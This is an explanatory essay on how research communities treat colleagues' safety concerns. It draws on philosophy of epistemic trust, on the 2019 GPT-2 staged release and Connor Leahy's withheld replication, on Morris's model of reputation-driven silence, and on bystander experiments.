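# Trust and respect for colleagues' safety concerns in research communities

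## What it means to respect a colleague's safety concern

A safety concern is a claim by someone in or near a research community that a piece of work may cause serious harm. An experiment might go wrong, or strangers might cause harm with a published result. Colleagues' response may matter beyond the case at hand, because other people see it and may remember it when they have doubts of their own.

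A researcher has finished a paper but is no longer sure that it is safe to publish. She thinks a person with modest skills could use the method to hurt people. She cannot prove it, and two of her co-authors need the publication, but she tells them anyway. They can laugh or mutter that she wants attention. They can ask her to spell out who would do what with the method, and then find out whether she is right. Or they can agree to hold the paper back until somebody has settled the matter, whatever they privately think of her reasoning. A group may respond in more than one of these ways, for example by joking about the concern at first and checking it a few days later.

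### Three demands

Respecting a colleague's safety concern can mean any of three things. The first is non-penalty, which means not penalising the person for raising the concern. The second is examination, in which someone competent looks into the claim and gives that person an answer. The third and most demanding is deference, which means holding back one's own work until the question is settled, even if one does not share the worry. In 2019, Connor Leahy asked AI researchers to respect others' safety concerns and not to penalise people for having them, even if they prove wrong. He explicitly included non-penalty but left some room for argument about what else "respect" requires.

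Some ways of respecting a colleague's safety concern demand much more than others. Not penalizing the colleague for raising it mostly requires restraint, although the community gives up one way of discouraging careless alarms. Examining the concern takes hours from people who understand the work, often the same people who would otherwise be running the next experiment. Deferring to the concern means abandoning the work or losing some months of it. It also gives the worried colleague something close to a veto, unless the community has agreed who decides that the question is closed, and by when.

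Respect for a colleague's safety concern can rule out penalizing her for raising it without requiring deference to it. Suppose a chemist warns a colleague that his new synthesis route would help a poisoner. He takes her memo to a toxicologist, who finds that the route is harder than one that any student textbook contains. He explains this to her, publishes on the date he had planned, and a month later nominates her for the department's safety committee. He has examined the concern and declined to defer to it, and she is no worse off for having spoken. Suppose instead that he shelves the paper to avoid a quarrel, never opens the memo, and stops inviting her to collaborate. Few people would call this respect, even though he has deferred completely.

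Deferring to a colleague's safety concern sets researchers back most when they are racing competitors. Labs that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete on speed because customers, investors and sought-after staff tend to favour whoever currently has the strongest model. A lab that stops for a safety check may therefore see a rival release first.

### Penalty, good faith and unfounded concerns

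A penalty is any harm a person suffers because they raised a concern, from ridicule and lost standing to dismissal. A researcher whose colleagues find a flaw in her argument has not been penalized, but she has been if they then stop answering her messages. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a public refutation is embarrassing however kindly people deliver it, and no rule will remove the embarrassment.

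People raise a concern in good faith when they sincerely believe it and have reasonable grounds for it at the time. Someone who invents a danger to delay a competitor fails the first condition, and someone who passes on a rumour she believes but could have checked in an afternoon fails the second. A concern can still have been raised in good faith if the feared harm never occurs, because the test is what the person could have known when she raised it.

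An unfounded concern is one that later evidence shows to have been wrong. This definition is narrower than ordinary usage because it excludes concerns that nobody tested and concerns about dangers that somebody averted. To an outsider, all three look alike because someone gave a warning and nothing bad happened. A concern can be unfounded and still have been raised in good faith. In that case it is hard to avoid penalizing the person who raised it, because colleagues have spent time or missed a publication date over a danger that did not exist, and they know who raised the concern.

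### Why scientists have to trust one another

Colleagues have to judge the person who raises a warning, because they cannot check every warning for themselves as they would check a proof. Scientists cannot do this even for ordinary results. They have to trust others, which means relying on them to act well or tell the truth where full checking is impossible.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues that it can be perfectly rational to believe something without possessing the evidence for it. His own examples include his beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding. If one person has good reasons to think that another has good reasons for a claim, then the first person has good reasons to believe the claim too. These reasons show only that the other person knows what she is talking about, and add nothing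 to the case for the claim itself. The chain of people relying on people therefore has to end with someone who holds the actual evidence. In Hardwig's view, someone who refused all such dependence would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, stress that Hardwig meant this to apply between experts as well as between laymen and experts. They explain that scientists are now so specialised that they often cannot evaluate their peers' claims even within their own field, and when they can, they lack the time. Replication does not solve this problem. According to Rolin, in *Trust in Science* (2020), scientists leave many results unrepeated because checking is costly and delays other projects, and because their profession values novelty more than repetition.

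In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig asked what makes it rational to take a colleague's word. His answer, as Rolin describes it, is evidence about her character, namely that she is honest, competent in the relevant field, conscientious, and able to judge the limits of her own knowledge. Hardwig thought science could not rely on rewards and punishments alone to make truthfulness in everyone's self-interest, partly because sanctions are often absent or ineffective. He concluded that "there are no 'people-proof' institutions." The philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold, whose work Rolin also discusses, adds that peer review was not meant to audit every stage of a project and that junior researchers can seldom retaliate against anyone. Heavier monitoring may also backfire, since some scientists take it as disrespect and stop trying to live up to the expectations of those who monitor them.

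Safety concerns fit Hardwig's description well. The person who raises one may have seen data that her colleagues have not, or may belong to a different speciality. She may also hesitate to circulate the details if they would themselves be harmful. Her colleagues then have to decide how seriously to take her before they can assess what she says, and they will look for roughly the four qualities on Hardwig's list. Self-assessment seems especially useful here, because a colleague who can say how confident she is and what finding would change her mind gives the others information they can use.

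Disagreements about safety concerns can also be about values more than facts. Rolin reports Torsten Wilholt's argument that, because every scientific judgement is uncertain, scientists risk accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, and somebody has to decide which mistake would be worse. Trusting a scientist therefore includes trusting her to weigh those mistakes sensibly. For a safety concern, the two mistakes are a false alarm and a missed danger. Two researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to speak up, because only one of them would rather delay ten harmless papers than publish one harmful one. Neither has necessarily made an error, so calling the more worried one irrational misdescribes the disagreement.

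The person who raises a safety concern also has to trust her colleagues. Rolin distinguishes epistemic trust, which is taking someone's word as a reason for belief, from social trust, which is counting on someone to cooperate and keep to shared norms. Colleagues who take a warning seriously place epistemic trust in the person who gives it. She has already had to place social trust in them before speaking, since she cannot check in advance how they will treat her.

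Miller and Freiman review critics of Hardwig's conclusion, some of whom reply that people rarely trust blindly, because they usually have indirect evidence, such as several independent reports of the same thing or an expert's record of correct predictions. Miller has answered that scientists often announce discoveries on defective evidence, and that listeners cannot tell these cases from sound ones.

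Machery's more recent objection, in *Science Without Trust* (2025), goes further. He accepts that scientists usually trust their collaborators but denies that they must. He defines trusting a scientist as assuming that she has good reasons for what she reports, and relying on her as assuming only that she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. He compares reliance to a baseball manager putting his best hitters in the line-up even though they fail more often than they succeed, and to a lost hiker who follows directions from someone unsure of the way, then asks the next person they meet.

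Machery's distinction concerns ordinary scientific reports, but it also helps with warnings, perhaps more than Hardwig's account does. (His reliance is a modest form of trust in the broad sense defined above.) Colleagues do not have to believe a safety concern in order to examine it. They need only think that the person raising it might be right, because she is competent and is honestly trying to be right. A short pause while someone looks into the matter resembles the hiker's behaviour, because both involve acting on information without being convinced by it. A long pause is harder to justify on that basis alone, and colleagues who give up a year's work will reasonably want to know whether her reasons are good.

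### Organised scepticism

Science also values scepticism, which looks like the opposite of trust. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, named four norms that he took to bind scientists. "Universalism" means judging claims by impersonal criteria, whoever makes them. "Communism" means that findings belong to the whole community. "Disinterestedness" means that scrutiny by fellow experts keeps scientists honest whatever their private motives. The fourth norm, organised scepticism, means that scientists temporarily suspend judgement and examine beliefs in a detached way, by the standards of evidence and logic. In Merton's account, they give no belief "uncritical respect", even those that other institutions treat as sacred.

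Scientific scepticism seems to conflict with any norm that tells scientists to respect a concern. A safety concern is a claim about the world, often a bold one based on little evidence, and good scientists habitually try to refute such claims. If respecting a concern means not doing this, scientists who respect it do their work less well. The norm of sharing results creates a further conflict. Merton treats secrecy as the opposite of this norm, and he observes that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when the motive isn't selfish. He gives the example of Henry Cavendish, whose later admirers regarded him with some disapproval because he kept important findings to himself. Merton's essay makes no exception for dangerous results. A researcher who withholds her paper because she fears misuse therefore starts at a disadvantage, because she has already broken a rule that her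 colleagues consider part of being a scientist.

Scientists usually reconcile scepticism with respect by questioning the claim and respecting the person. The norm of universalism supports this, since it requires them to judge a claim without regard to its author's nationality, class or personal qualities. It seems only fair that they should also not judge the author by a bad claim. On this view, examining a safety concern is itself a form of respect, and a colleague who critiques it line by line treats it better than one who nods and changes the subject. Scepticism may even be a source of trust. In *Dylematy wiarygodności w nauce*, Sztompka holds that the scientific community's trustworthiness depends on its keeping to Merton's norms, which include organised scepticism. Working scientists seem to act on a similar idea. In field research that Miller and Freiman summarise, the philosopher Susann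 Wagenknecht watched members of a research team ask their collaborators clarifying questions and judge from the answers how far to trust them.

Separating doubt about a claim from doubt about the person who raised it answers the objection that respect means going easy on the claim. It also shows how colleagues can examine a concern without penalising the person for raising it. It does not answer the complaint about deference, which is about stopping work and has little to do with how people argue. The separation works best where colleagues can inspect the evidence. Where they cannot, Hardwig's argument applies, and they have to judge the claim partly by judging the person. Her competence and record then become relevant to whether the concern is true, so it is hard to doubt the claim without also doubting her. A colleague who has been wrong before may get a slower hearing next time, and it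 is not always clear whether this is a penalty or a sensible use of information.

Prejudice can also distort that judgement of the person. Rolin describes testimonial injustice, in which a listener's prejudice lowers a speaker's credibility, and argues that trust can hardly be rational when titles and positions do not reliably show who deserves to be believed. Miller and Freiman report her earlier argument that sexist bias can lead scientists to distrust women's claims without good reason, and that systematic distrust of this kind distorts what a whole community accepts as knowledge. A safety concern is especially vulnerable to such bias when colleagues cannot easily check it. They may discount it because of who raised it, while sincerely believing that they are sceptical of the claim itself.

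## The GPT-2 release and the first statement of the norm in AI

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a new language model, GPT-2, and explained in the same blog post why it was withholding most of it. A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of writing from the internet. Given a few opening lines, it could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, which was new. One sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, with a plausibly named biologist from La Paz.

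The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI published a paper, some of the code and a version less than a tenth as large. It withheld the bigger versions because it feared that people would use them to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was right. In May it began calling the plan staged release, with larger versions to follow as it learned how people used the smaller ones.

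AI researchers usually publish a trained model with the paper about it, so that others can check the results and build on them. OpenAI was therefore asking a lot of its colleagues. They had to accept a paper they could not fully check, and anyone able to rebuild the model had to keep the copy private, since a single public copy would end the experiment.

### Why OpenAI held the model back

Much of what outsiders know about the decision comes from Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. One interviewee, a senior OpenAI employee whom the thesis calls "Cameron", recalled that staff had played with the model during 2018 and found it confusing and worrying. Some told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, he used it to generate fake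 news about Theresa May and Brexit and posted the samples for his colleagues, which alarmed them further. In January, researchers at Google wrote about a related system and listed generating realistic long articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and others expected Google to publish without special precautions, and they wanted to frame the subject first.

Cameron told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 mattered because of possible misuse but was "also a symbolic thing". He expected progress to speed up and thought researchers had to start changing their publication habits while the change still looked like a joke, or they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important. The worry about misuse seems to have been sincere, but critics who suspected OpenAI of using GPT-2 to send a message were partly right.

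### The accusation of hype

Many researchers called the decision a publicity stunt. One pointed out on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by only 0.8 points, and added, "So it's dangerous now." Others complained that OpenAI had let journalists try the model before scientists could. OpenAI was moving away from its non-profit status that year and raising capital, so critics could easily point to a motive for seeking publicity.

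In Shevlane's account, researchers reacted so badly to the warning partly because they heard it as a claim for credit, since a lab that calls its own work dangerous has to say that the work can do something new. University researchers already resented industry labs for marketing their papers too well. Many also feared that exaggerated stories about AI would lead to disappointment and then to funding cuts, as had happened before. They preferred to play down the pace of progress in public, but OpenAI had emphasized it.

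This difficulty applies to anyone who raises a concern about her own results. Colleagues may think a biologist is vain if she warns that her own experiment is dangerous, or jealous if she warns about a rival's, but they learn nothing about either experiment by guessing at her motives.

Some of the criticism was more serious than the jokes. Several critics thought GPT-2 was an ordinary step in mainstream research, so it was unclear what one lab could achieve by withholding it. An assistant professor at New York University was confident that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Other researchers told Shevlane that knowledge nearly always benefits society, or that governments should be the ones to stop misuse because researchers have no power over users. A few critics accepted the decision itself. One tweeted that OpenAI had been right to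 withhold the larger model but had explained its reasons to the wrong audience, the press.

### Leahy's copy

In early June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2 and would publish his copy on 1 July unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project. Through a programme for researchers, Google had given him free computing time that he later valued at around $43,000. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's secrecy had made the model more attractive to him, because "it was much cooler to do something scary", and that he had seen OpenAI as a big organisation hoarding information out of greed.

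Leahy's announcement was a long essay that defended releasing the model and asked readers to show him where he was wrong. He emailed OpenAI at the same time, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, who ran the company's policy team, and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark told him more about possible misuse than OpenAI had published, including details of Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy found them friendly and came away thinking that release was more dangerous than he had thought, but he still planned to go ahead.

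He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris conceded that publishing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, since making it easier to generate babble matters little compared with the far more powerful systems that may follow. But he argued that labs will need time to make those later systems safe, and will find it hard to take that time if the field expects everyone to publish at once. OpenAI's delay was an early attempt to make such caution the norm, and anyone who overrode it would weaken that norm, whether or not GPT-2 itself was dangerous.

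Leahy agreed immediately. He told Shevlane that he saw a small chance of GPT-2 becoming a case study in how the field set its norms, and he did not want to be its famous first defector. Six days after his first essay he published another, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, to explain why he would not release the model. In it he pleaded with the field, when colleagues' worries prove wrong, not to "penalize them for having such concerns". He wrote that researchers should be able to postpone a release for further checks without fear of ridicule, and that if they could not, the result would be a race to the bottom on safety.

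Shlegeris's argument works best when the safety concern is weak. If GPT-2 had been plainly dangerous, Leahy could have justified withholding it without appealing to precedent. Because it probably was not, the world lost little when he withheld it, and doing so might still have helped build a useful habit. But the same reasoning would support deferring to almost any concern, and researchers who decide that one delay was pointless may expect the next to be pointless too. Leahy's essay leaves open how a community should distinguish concerns worth deferring to from those where deferring would only set a good example.

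### A copy that did not work

Leahy's model turned out to be much worse than GPT-2. In an *Addendum* (2019) to the essay, he gave its scores, which OpenAI had helped him establish, on three standard tests. The scores measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

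His copy scored more than twelve times worse than the original on LAMBADA. He doubted it could write as well as even the small model OpenAI had already released. He blamed differences in his training setup and admitted that he had also botched his evaluation by letting test data mix with training data. He had used the same amount of hardware as OpenAI, followed the paper closely, and assumed the result would be equally good.

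He still withheld the copy. In the *Addendum* he explained that someone might use it as a starting point and save much of the computation needed to train a better model, and that publishing it would undermine what he had just written about trust. He was franker in a comment to a reader, saying that when he discovered the failure, he at first thought he might as well publish, since most of the danger was gone, and that his decision not to was "mostly symbolic". He wanted to signal cooperation before somebody succeeded where he had failed.

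Leahy's restraint therefore did not prevent anyone from getting a working copy of GPT-2. It is evidence about how a person comes to respect a norm, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether the norm prevents harm.

### Persuasion or flattery

In an online discussion of the essays, one reader argued that Leahy had changed his mind because important people had made him feel valued. Leahy, who had described himself as somewhat paranoid, had expected OpenAI to ignore or antagonise him, but its researchers gave him an hour of their time. The reader suspected that if the same arguments had reached him as anonymous insults, he would have published out of spite. The failure of Leahy's copy gave the reader further reason for doubt, because a student who had announced a historic act could save face by writing about why he was nobly withholding a model that did not work.

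Another participant replied that the order of events counted against this. The most prestigious people involved, at OpenAI, were kind to Leahy and did not change his decision. He had also promised to read every response, whoever sent it, and had answered critics who were merely rude. His written reasons made sense, which the participant would not expect if vanity alone had driven the decision. The participant conceded that status probably played some part, and that Leahy was less tempted to publish the copy because it had failed.

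The reply is persuasive about OpenAI but weaker on Shlegeris. Leahy told Shevlane that he greatly admired the institute where Shlegeris worked, so the call that changed his mind differed from the earlier one both in the argument he heard and in whose approval was at stake. Nobody can tell which difference mattered from a single case, especially one known mainly through Leahy's own account. The sceptical reader later made the milder claim that respectful treatment was a precondition for Leahy's change of mind, and that somebody still had to make the arguments. This version fits the facts well, and it supports the norm Leahy proposed, because if people listen better to those who take them seriously, a field that ridicules its dissenters will persuade fewer of them.

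The participants also disagreed about Leahy's manners. One thought he should have written to OpenAI privately and waited a few days before issuing a public ultimatum. But Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have contacted Leahy if Leahy had kept his plans private.

### Who deferred, and why

Many people besides Leahy were able to attempt a copy. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It said these conversations were awkward because they required candour about unreleased work and nobody knew whom to approach in each organisation.

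The clearest case of deference came from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that built a similar text generator and published only a 345-million-parameter version. Its researchers said publicly that OpenAI overrated the danger of fake news and underrated the benefits of better writing tools, and they doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. They still followed OpenAI's release schedule, citing "much respect for our colleagues who have thought hard about these issues".

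Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, also announced that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that overtaking it would have been unfair, and that it expected OpenAI to publish soon. This was courtesy about credit more than respect for a safety concern, although the effect was the same. NVIDIA, which sells the chips used to train such models, built one more than five times the size of GPT-2 and did not release it. Cameron, an OpenAI employee, said NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity, but he had some interest in believing that OpenAI's warnings had worked. NVIDIA did publish the training code, and a student who had copied GPT-2 himself thought that a high-school pupil with enough money could use it to train such a model.

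Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first held back the largest version of their model, Grover, but published the training code, which OpenAI had not done. They had built Grover to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it, and readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he was not worried about the model and thought secrecy was the greater danger, but he had heard from colleagues who were worried and did not want to "rub people the wrong way". He sent the full model to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google.

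Companies could keep to such a policy more easily than universities because they review papers before publication and can tell employees not to publish. Shevlane describes models that Google, Microsoft and Facebook quietly withheld, wholly or partly, because of risk, though he could not get their authors to talk to him. Critics of Google argued in 2020 that this power also has a downside, after the company's reviewers held up a paper on the dangers of language models and Timnit Gebru, one of the paper's authors, left Google.

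### Who published

On 20 August 2019 OpenAI noted that nobody had yet released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released one. It scored slightly worse on tests than the largest GPT-2 and better than the next size down. Google had again supplied the computing time, and had asked them to release the model quietly to avoid the attention that Leahy's copy had drawn. The computing time was worth about $500,000 at list prices, but most of it went on failed experiments, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could copy GPT-2 for under $10,000. He and Cohen argued that if copying was so easy, staged release gave attackers the model before everyone else.

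In September a team at Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model than GPT-2 that let users choose the style of the text, including that of an online forum for conspiracy theories. The team argued that other scientists needed the model to reproduce the results and study defences, and that scientists could not be relied on to restrain themselves. Before publishing, it consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil-society groups together, and worked through a list of questions about possible harms. It did not contact OpenAI's policy team. The Partnership's staff made no recommendation for or against release, and Salesforce told Shevlane that its answers to the questions were confidential. A private checklist is better than nothing, but the colleagues whose concern Salesforce was overriding had no chance to respond to it.

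Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a comparable model out of public reach for four to seven months, which he calls a partial success. Most of the groups he identified held back for a while, including several that thought OpenAI was mistaken. But where any group can act alone, the least worried one decides for all, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Deferring also required fairly little sacrifice in this case, because the groups that did so continued their research and delayed making a model available for download by some months. No one knows how many would have waited years or stopped a project altogether.

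### Outsiders who could not check

OpenAI shared the larger models with only four outside research groups. A team at Cornell University studied whether readers believed the models' text, and one at the Middlebury Institute studied its use by extremists. Researchers at the University of Oregon looked for bias, and others at the University of Texas at Austin tried to detect machine-written passages. OpenAI approved each project, and everyone else had to wait for the public release.

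Many researchers resented this for reasons beyond pride. One doctoral student told Shevlane that he doubted other people's advances unless he could probe them himself. A postdoctoral researcher thought that people would not understand a model's good or bad uses until many of them had tried it. OpenAI was in effect asking its peers to take its word about a danger while it kept the evidence. Hardwig's account of trust allows for such cases if the listener has reason to think the speaker honest and competent, but much of the audience already suspected OpenAI of seeking attention.

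OpenAI's answer, as another employee told Shevlane, was that AI researchers could help to detect machine-written text but had no idea how someone might use it to topple a government in East Africa, which was a question for specialists in disinformation. The doctoral student himself noticed another drawback of wider sharing. He said with a laugh that "it's too late" once researchers have probed a public model thoroughly enough to learn that people can misuse it.

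Still, the restrictions seem to have backfired. Zellers and his colleagues had applied for access to GPT-2. OpenAI offered them a demonstration of a smaller version, without the underlying model, and they could not change how it chose words, which they wanted to study. They decided they could do no useful research with this and built Grover. The two Brown students had also set out to study GPT-2, failed to get it, and emailed some of its creators for technical advice but got no reply. Shevlane argues that OpenAI's refusals led directly to the copies that undid its plan.

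This part of the episode suggests a practical limit on deference. Researchers may wait for a time on a colleague's word, but they wait less willingly if they cannot examine the concern. If they cannot get an answer either, those with the ability may rebuild the thing that worried their colleague. In April 2019 a member of OpenAI's policy team pointed out to Cameron that OpenAI itself had nowhere near enough research to decide well about the larger models. The outsiders it turned away could have done some of that research, though giving them access would have raised the chance of a leak.

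### The full release and its aftermath

OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 on 5 November 2019. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. In a survey by its partners at Cornell, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of ten, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. But the Middlebury team showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, a rate the company judged too low for the detector to be used alone.

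OpenAI presented the release as the last step of its original plan, meant to give the field a complete test case. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed. Solaiman and colleagues described staged release as a way to gain time between model sizes to study risks and benefits in an accompanying report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Shevlane found the report cautiously optimistic, since the feared wave of machine-written disinformation on public platforms had not yet appeared.

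It is hard to settle whether the concern about GPT-2 was unfounded. The absence of visible misuse in nine months counts against the concern, particularly because a version that readers found nearly as credible as the full model had been public since August. But OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat, and careful users of fake text try to avoid detection. Later events further weaken the claim about this particular model. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of its class for around $20, and that much larger ones were freely available. The broader worry that language models would make deception easier could still be right, since GPT-2 may just have been too weak to bear it out.

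Clark himself came close to this view. In *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), written when he was at Anthropic, he looked back at a time when "wild-eyed technologists" had used a language model to make very confident claims about the future. In a passage Willison quotes, he argued that forecasts of AI risk based on a good understanding of the technology will come true at some point, but that people have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of the harms. He thought this was a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now, and he had grown wary of giving governments powers they would not give back. He still supported one recommendation from the GPT-2 announcement, that governments should monitor AI's capabilities and social effects more systematically.

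Clark is a little hard on his younger self, since OpenAI said in 2019 that it was unsure of its decision. Many listeners remembered only the alarm. Shortly after the retrospective, Clark explained in *Import AI 377* that he airs his uncertainty in public partly in reaction to overconfident statements by others in AI policy. That may be good practice for anyone who raises a concern, but the reception of GPT-2 suggests that hedging protects people from ridicule less than one might hope.

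### What the episode tested

The GPT-2 release mainly tested deference, one of the norm's three demands, because OpenAI's plan depended on other people's willingness to hold back. It only partly tested examination, since most of those who wanted to examine the concern had no access to the model. It hardly tested non-penalty, the demand that Leahy stated most plainly. People did ridicule OpenAI, and Leahy later told Shevlane that the field's default attitude was "publish everything or we will make fun of you". But the ridicule fell mostly on a company with its own policy team and friendly contacts in the press. Cameron had expected a bad reception and gone ahead. The mockery did not stop OpenAI from using staged release again in 2021, for an image-recognition model called CLIP. A doctoral student with the same doubts about her own paper would have had far less protection, and if the treatment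 of OpenAI persuaded her to keep quiet, interviewers would have had no record of it.

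## What speaking up costs, and why researchers stay silent

Because researchers who keep quiet leave little evidence, most of what economists and psychologists know about silence comes from theory, experiments, and people who did speak. These sources suggest that a group can lose a safety concern in two different ways. A researcher may believe the danger is real but keep quiet to protect her standing, or she may see that her colleagues are relaxed and decide there is no danger.

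### An honest adviser with a reputation to protect

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models the fear of losing one's standing. Its opening example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad remedy for racism. If she tells a policy maker this, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist, because a racist would give the same advice. If she minds this enough, she will recommend affirmative action even though she believes it is a mistake.

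The model also fits a researcher who fears that colleagues will call her an alarmist. Suppose a project is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. The researcher sees evidence that is correct with probability γ, which is more than a half but less than one. She tells the head of her lab that the project is dangerous or harmless, he decides how cautious to be, and later he learns the truth. He starts out believing with probability λ that she is honest, meaning that she shares his aims. Otherwise she is an alarmist, who wants as much caution as possible whatever the evidence. They then repeat these steps with another project. Morris notes that the biased adviser could also be someone who shares the decision maker's aims but is certain from the outset which answer is right, which is close to what people usually mean by an alarmist.

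Morris solves the model backwards, starting from the last meeting. There the researcher no longer needs to protect her reputation, so she tells the truth if she is honest and warns if she is an alarmist. The more the lab head trusts her, the more readily he acts on her warning, so both types want to reach that meeting with a good reputation. At the first meeting, an alarmist must warn more often than an honest researcher does. Otherwise warnings would not damage her reputation, and she would have no reason not to warn every time. A warning therefore always lowers the speaker's reputation and a reassurance always raises it, whatever the truth turns out to be.

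In the simplest case, the honest researcher always reports what she sees and the alarmist always warns. After a warning that proves right, the lab head's trust in the researcher falls from λ to λγ / (λγ + 1 − λ). After one that proves wrong, γ is replaced by 1 − γ in both places, and trust falls further. If her evidence is right three times in four, Morris's formulas give these results:

| Trust beforehand | After a correct warning | After a false warning | After a reassurance |
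|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 20% | 100% |
| 90% | 87% | 69% | 100% |

The researcher loses some trust even when her warning is correct, because an alarmist never misses a real danger, whereas an honest researcher misses a quarter of them. A correct warning is therefore slightly more typical of an alarmist. Reassurance earns complete trust only because the alarmist in this version of the model never reassures. In other versions, the alarmist sometimes does so to protect her reputation, and reassurance earns less trust.

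An honest researcher who sees signs of danger now has to choose between improving the current decision by warning the lab head and protecting her future influence by not sounding like an alarmist. Even if she isn't vain or ambitious, she may choose influence because she wants people to listen to her about the next project. But if honest researchers offer reassurance no matter what they see, the lab head learns nothing from it either. Morris shows that when reputation matters enough, advice conveys no information at all.

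With the numbers in the first row of the table, complete honesty breaks down only if the next decision matters about twelve times as much as the present one, though this threshold varies with the case. Morris points out that reputation is sure to silence advisers only on relatively unimportant questions, where silence does least harm. On this account, a researcher who expects a catastrophe will say so, but one with a small doubt may not, even though a serious hazard can look like a small doubt at first. A researcher may also have decades of later decisions to think about, as well as jobs and grants, and Morris's result does not depend on why she cares about her reputation.

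The result depends on some other assumptions. The model assumes that the lab head suspects bias in only one direction. If he is equally wary of alarmists and of enthusiasts who call everything safe, an honest researcher can tell the truth again, at least when she has only two possible answers to give. When speakers can answer on a finer scale, Morris expects them to cluster towards the middle. The model also assumes that the adviser can offer only her expert judgement. If she could prove afterwards what she had seen, concern for her reputation would make her honest. A researcher can therefore protect herself somewhat by turning a hunch into something colleagues can check, though early safety concerns are often hunches. Finally, the model leaves out people who value telling the truth for its own sake, who would be more likely to speak.

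Morris finds that one remedy, having the lab head forget who warned him, could help or hurt. Honest researchers would speak freely, but alarmists would no longer have a reason to restrain themselves, and the lab head would never learn which advisers to trust. Confidential reporting schemes face a similar problem.

Avoiding penalties for people who speak up also looks harder in the model than it did in Leahy's essay on GPT-2. The lab head in the model bears no grudge and never ridicules anyone, but he draws a reasonable conclusion from limited information, and an honest researcher still loses standing. A community can stop people from jeering at a colleague much more easily than it can stop them from privately thinking less of her.

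### Reading safety from other people's calm

The researcher in Morris's model knows what she has seen, but people in a group may never work out what they are seeing. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires in a small room, then piped white smoke through a vent in the wall. Students who were alone typically noticed the smoke within five seconds, and 75 per cent of them reported it. When three students sat together, the first to notice took about 20 seconds. Somebody reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups, although it eventually filled the room. When a student sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, only 10 per cent of students reported it.

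Only 38 per cent of the three-person groups reported the smoke. Gizmodo repeats the researchers' calculation that, if each person had a 75 per cent chance of reporting it and decided independently, at least one member would do so 98 per cent of the time. There were only eight groups, but the gap is large.

In a passage that Grace (2021) quotes, Latané and Darley reported that the students who stayed put had decided the smoke was something else, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two of them thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly, and carried on with the questionnaire. The students did not say they had been hiding their fear, and almost all said they had paid little attention to the others in the room. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which each person takes the others' calm as a sign that they know something.

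This can easily happen in a research group. Someone sees a worrying result on a slide and notices that nobody else looks worried. Two of her experienced colleagues may be keeping quiet for the reasons in Morris's model, but she cannot see those reasons. They seem untroubled, so she revises her own opinion. People can come to believe the work is safe because a few colleagues kept quiet to protect their reputations.

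Another experiment by Darley and Latané helps to separate the effect of seeing calm people from that of merely having company. Students talked over an intercom from separate rooms, and one speaker, following a script, appeared to have a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 per cent went for help, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who believed four were. The students could not see one another, so they could not have been misled by others' calm, and those who did not go for help seem to have assumed that somebody else would act.

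If bystanders responded independently at these rates, though, the chance that at least one would help would be about 85 per cent for every group size, because the larger groups had more people to make up for each person's reluctance. In the smoke-filled room, a group was only half as likely as a lone student to raise the alarm. The emergencies differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that seeing others stay calm does more to prevent a response than thinking someone else will deal with the problem. It may therefore help to ask people for their concerns separately, before they hear what others think.

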